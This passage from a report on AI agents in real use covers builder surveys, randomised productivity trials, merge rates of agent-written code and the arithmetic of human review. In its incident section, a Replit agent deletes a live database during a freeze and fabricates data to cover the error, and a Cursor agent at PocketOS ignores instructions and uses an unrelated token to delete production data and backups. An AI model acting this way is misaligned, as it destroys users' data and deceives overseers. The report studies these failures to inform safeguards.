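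Removing tasks that agents have mastered can also hide progress on tests of open-ended work. Putting one task with a score of 100% back into a set of 11 tasks that average 65% would raise the average to 68%. This correction is small, but it would grow with every task that Epoch hands over to agents, and Epoch's average score could stay flat while agents took on more of its work.

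## Agents in real use: surveys, trials and incident reports

A failed benchmark task harms nobody, but an agent's mistake in a company may reach a customer if no colleague catches it first. Evidence from real use includes these consequences and checks. It is harder to interpret than a test score, though, because people choose which tasks to give an agent and which failures to report.

### What builders of agents report

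For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in use and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main survey results come from the 86 respondents whose agents were serving users, at least in a pilot. They collected the data between April and November 2025, when the interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3.

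Most of these agents did little without a person stepping in. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said it takes fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the sequence of work in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. Another agent investigates software failures but isn't allowed to change the live system, so it writes a report for an engineer.

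Checking also relies most often on people. Of 31 respondents, 74% said they have experts, operators or users check the agent's results, 52% said they use a language model as a judge, and 42% said they use fixed rules (they could choose more than one). Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark of their own. Some teams have a model score its confidence in each answer, and an expert then checks the doubtful answers and a random sample of the rest.

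Pan and colleagues conclude from limited evidence that reliability is the biggest challenge in developing agents. Eleven of 29 respondents ranked "core technical performance" first, a category that also covers speed, computing resources and the ability to serve more users. *AlphaEval* (2026) reports a similar result from a more specific question. Of 27 companies linked to a startup accelerator, 16 named unstable or inconsistent output as a challenge, more than named any other. Both samples are small and leave out most teams that tried agents and gave up.

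More recent interviews suggest that builders still have trouble measuring reliability. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents, and 18 said they lacked a trustworthy way to tell whether an agent's output was good. One had run the same model in the same harness twice, got different scores, and couldn't tell whether a failure came from chance or from a flaw in the design. Interviewees also described agents that got better or worse because the provider had updated the model, even though the team had changed nothing. A company's earlier test results may therefore not apply to the agent it is running now.

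In usage data from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every action to watching for problems.

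The median stretch of independent work lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions up to April, found that each instruction led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. Anthropic can see whether tests passed during a session, but not whether anyone later used the code.

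### Randomised trials

From February to June 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 tasks in their own projects, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster. The result is now mainly of historical interest because it describes the tools of that period.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February (METR, 2026).

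| Group | Time needed with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both newer intervals include zero effect. METR considers the second trial unreliable, mainly because it missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made recruitment harder.

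A trial can miss a large effect if developers withhold some of their tasks. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on the tasks developers submit and 50% on those they withhold. If the withheld tasks would make up a quarter of their working time without AI, the true saving is about 16%, but the trial would find 5%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to correct for missing tasks and developers and estimates a 20% speedup. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favour a large effect, so the 20% figure is not a best guess.

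The first trial had the same problem to some extent. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. A newer problem in the second trial was that some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. METR thinks that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much.

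Asking developers how much time they save is no substitute for measuring it. Participants in METR's first study thought they were faster with AI when they were actually slower. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that freelancers in an earlier trial underestimated their gain. They finished a small programming task 56% faster with GitHub Copilot but put the improvement at about 35%.

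The largest workplace trials also tested Copilot, when it still mainly suggested code as people typed. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites one with 4,867 developers at three companies, which found an average productivity gain of 26%, mostly among junior staff. Senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that some workplace trials found no significant change in the number of accepted code changes, while others found a significant increase.

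Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 indicators of productivity or related outcomes, and a typical study uses about five. Of the 14 studies in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), nine measured the time to finish a task, four counted saved changes to the code, and one counted lines of code. All 14 came out between 2022 and 2025, so none tested the agents of 2026.

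The amount of code can also rise much faster than useful output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents must have more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers if each line is as good and concise as before 2025. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. There is also no comparison group of similar researchers working without agents.

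Trials outside programming are rarer. In Ju and Aral's *Collaborating with AI agents* (2025), 2,310 participants made advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. Working with an agent raised productivity, improved some aspects of the advertisements' quality and worsened others.

### Agent-written code in public projects

Many open-source projects work in public, so researchers can see what happens to agents' code without running a trial. A contributor proposes a change in a pull request, and the project's maintainers either merge the change into the code or close the request. The AIDev dataset has 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 projects, according to *VeeReview* (2026).

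In the 256 projects that *Will It Survive?* (2026) selected from AIDev, maintainers merged 50% of agent pull requests (2,302 of 4,563) and 76% of human ones (2,386 of 3,132). Differences in quality may not explain the whole gap, because agents and people may propose different kinds of change, and a maintainer may already know and trust a human contributor.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Watanabe and colleagues, in which projects merged pull requests created with Claude Code less often than the same authors' other pull requests to the same projects. Differences between authors or projects therefore can't explain the gap, but differences between tasks might, since people may give agents different tasks from the ones they do themselves.

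Whether a pull request gets merged is an imperfect measure of the quality of its code. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined more than 33,000 agent pull requests and found that the unmerged ones were most often abandoned, meaning they were closed after little or no human attention. Some projects also merge agents' changes with almost no review. METR's study avoided both problems because maintainers reviewed every patch they received.

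Comparisons between agents have a further problem. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), OpenAI's Codex had an acceptance rate of 83% and GitHub Copilot 45%. However, *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which looked at agents' fixes for slow or inefficient code, found that acceptance depended heavily on the project's history:

| Share of earlier agent pull requests the project had merged | New fixes accepted |
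|---|---|
| 40% or less | 33% |
| Between 40% and 90% | 57% |
| More than 90% | 84% |

Suppose two agents write equally good code, and projects accept it at the rates in the top and bottom rows. If the first agent sends 80% of its work to high-acceptance projects and the rest to low-acceptance ones, and the second does the reverse, their acceptance rates will be 74% and 43%. That 31-point gap is almost as large as the one between Codex and Copilot. Part of the difference between projects may reflect the quality of the agents' earlier work, so adjusting for a project's history could hide a real difference between agents. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) also points out that these comparisons mix the effects of the model, the tool and the people using it.

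Maintainers sometimes regret a merge and may later undo it. *Will It Survive?* follows 1,470 merged agent pull requests and 1,332 human ones to see when someone modifies the code. Modification is only a rough sign of failure, since a programmer may change good code to add a feature, and bad code can stay untouched for years because nobody uses it. To count how often maintainers undo agents' changes, researchers would have to read why each change was made.

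### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with a coding agent from Replit. He had put the project under a "code and action freeze", meaning nothing in the live system should change. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent nevertheless deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), it also fabricated data that covered up the error.

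The freeze was an instruction to the agent not to change the database, but no technical safeguard enforced it, and the agent still had the access it needed to make changes. Replit later began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, so an agent's work on new code can't affect real records.

A similar failure happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, whose software handles bookings and payments for car rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent's standing instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

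When the agent ran into an obstacle, it tried to get past it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. PointGuard AI's *AI Agent Deletes Production Database in Nine Seconds and Apologizes* explains that the agent used an access token created for managing domain names. Railway's system didn't require confirmation, and in nine seconds the command deleted the live database and the backups stored with it.

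PocketOS took 30 hours to restore service. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive helped restore data after the founder's post about the incident spread widely, but that rebuilding all the records would take weeks. A token limited to domain names would have prevented the deletion, and backups stored elsewhere would have made it much less serious.

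Both agents later wrote that they had broken their instructions. These statements got a lot of attention, but they are poor evidence of the cause because a model can write a plausible explanation of any event. The record of commands and permissions is better evidence. In both cases, the public account also comes mainly from the affected customer.

An interviewee told Lyu and colleagues about a comparable case. An agent had started several thousand smaller agents, which lost track of their instructions when their working memory overflowed and deleted a user's home directory. Lyu and colleagues recommend enforcing important restrictions outside the prompt, by limiting permissions, isolating the agent from other systems and requiring a person's approval for risky actions. About 81% of the builders surveyed rated this approach effective.

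Incident reports show that a failure can happen, but not how often. Anthropic classified about 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls, or roughly 8,000, as irreversible, but it doesn't know how many of those were mistakes. Nobody can calculate a failure rate by combining the incident reports with Anthropic's data, because they cover different sets of agents.

Dramatic failures are also more likely to be reported publicly, because a deleted database stops a business while a wrong figure in a spreadsheet may go unnoticed. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) warns that staff without engineering training are building agents that their companies depend on but nobody monitors. Those agents' failures are unlikely to appear in any incident database.

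### When a 90% agent is good enough

Whether an agent is reliable enough for a job depends on how easily people can check its work and how much harm the remaining errors do. Suppose an agent gets a share $p$ of its tasks right. A reviewer checks every result, catches a share $d$ of the errors, and redoes those tasks from scratch. If a check takes time $r$ and doing the task by hand takes time $w$, then

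$$\text{average time} = r + (1-p)\,d\,w, \qquad \text{errors left} = (1-p)(1-d)$$

The table applies this to three invented jobs. In each, the agent gets 90% of tasks right, the reviewer catches 90% of the errors, and a person would need 30 minutes to do each task alone.

| Job | Time to check | Average time with the agent | Errors left | Errors the employer can accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting replies to customers | 5 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 1% | 2% |
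| Searching code for security flaws | 28 minutes | 30.7 minutes | 1% | 2% |
| Calculating medicine doses | 5 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 1% | 0.1% |

The agent is very useful for the replies, because it saves almost three quarters of the time and leaves few enough errors. It saves just as much time on the doses, but leaves ten times too many errors. It is useless for the security work. The reviewer has to search nearly all the code again to confirm that the agent hasn't missed a flaw, so the job takes slightly longer than without the agent.

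Review also lowers the success rate that an agent needs. If the employer can accept a share $E$ of errors, the agent must get at least this share of tasks right:

$$p = 1-\frac{E}{1-d}$$

Review lowers the requirement for the replies from 98% to 80%. For the doses, it lowers the requirement from 99.9% to 99%, which is still far above 90%. Review doesn't help if the agent's action takes effect before anyone sees it, as at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds and a reviewer could not have caught it.

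These figures also assume that the reviewer stays alert. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by looking only at the output. If the reviewer of customer replies caught half the errors, 5% of the replies would go out with errors, which is more than the employer can accept. Human review also becomes harder to sustain as agents produce more, according to interviews at 12 companies in *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026). At five minutes each, 1,000 replies a day would take 83 hours to check.

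A company can reduce that work by setting a confidence threshold and reviewing only the results below it. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this with 16 agents on 750 audits of patient records. One audit asked whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent gave a verdict and its confidence. If the agent keeps a share $c$ of the cases and gets a share $a$ of those right, and people get a share $h$ of the others right, the overall success rate is

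$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,h$$

No clinicians actually reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that people would get 90% of them right. They chose each agent's threshold on half the audits, aiming for an overall success rate of at least 76% with a margin for error, and tested it on the other half. Two agents that were almost equally accurate on their own needed very different amounts of review:

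| Agent | Correct without review | Sent to a person | Correct among those kept | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 78% | 82.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 84% | 85.6% |

Claude Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence scores better separated correct results from incorrect ones (discrimination of 0.68, compared with 0.60 for GPT-5.4). Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence scores took only five values, none of which gave a workable threshold, so it met the target only when a person reviewed every case.

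The amount of review needed is less certain than it looks in the table, because agents that report few confidence levels may have to send people many more cases than the target requires. The results also depend on how skilled the reviewers are assumed to be. No threshold could raise overall success above 90%, because even the agents' most confident verdicts were right less often than that. A hospital that needed 95% would therefore need better reviewers or a better agent, however many cases it sent to people.
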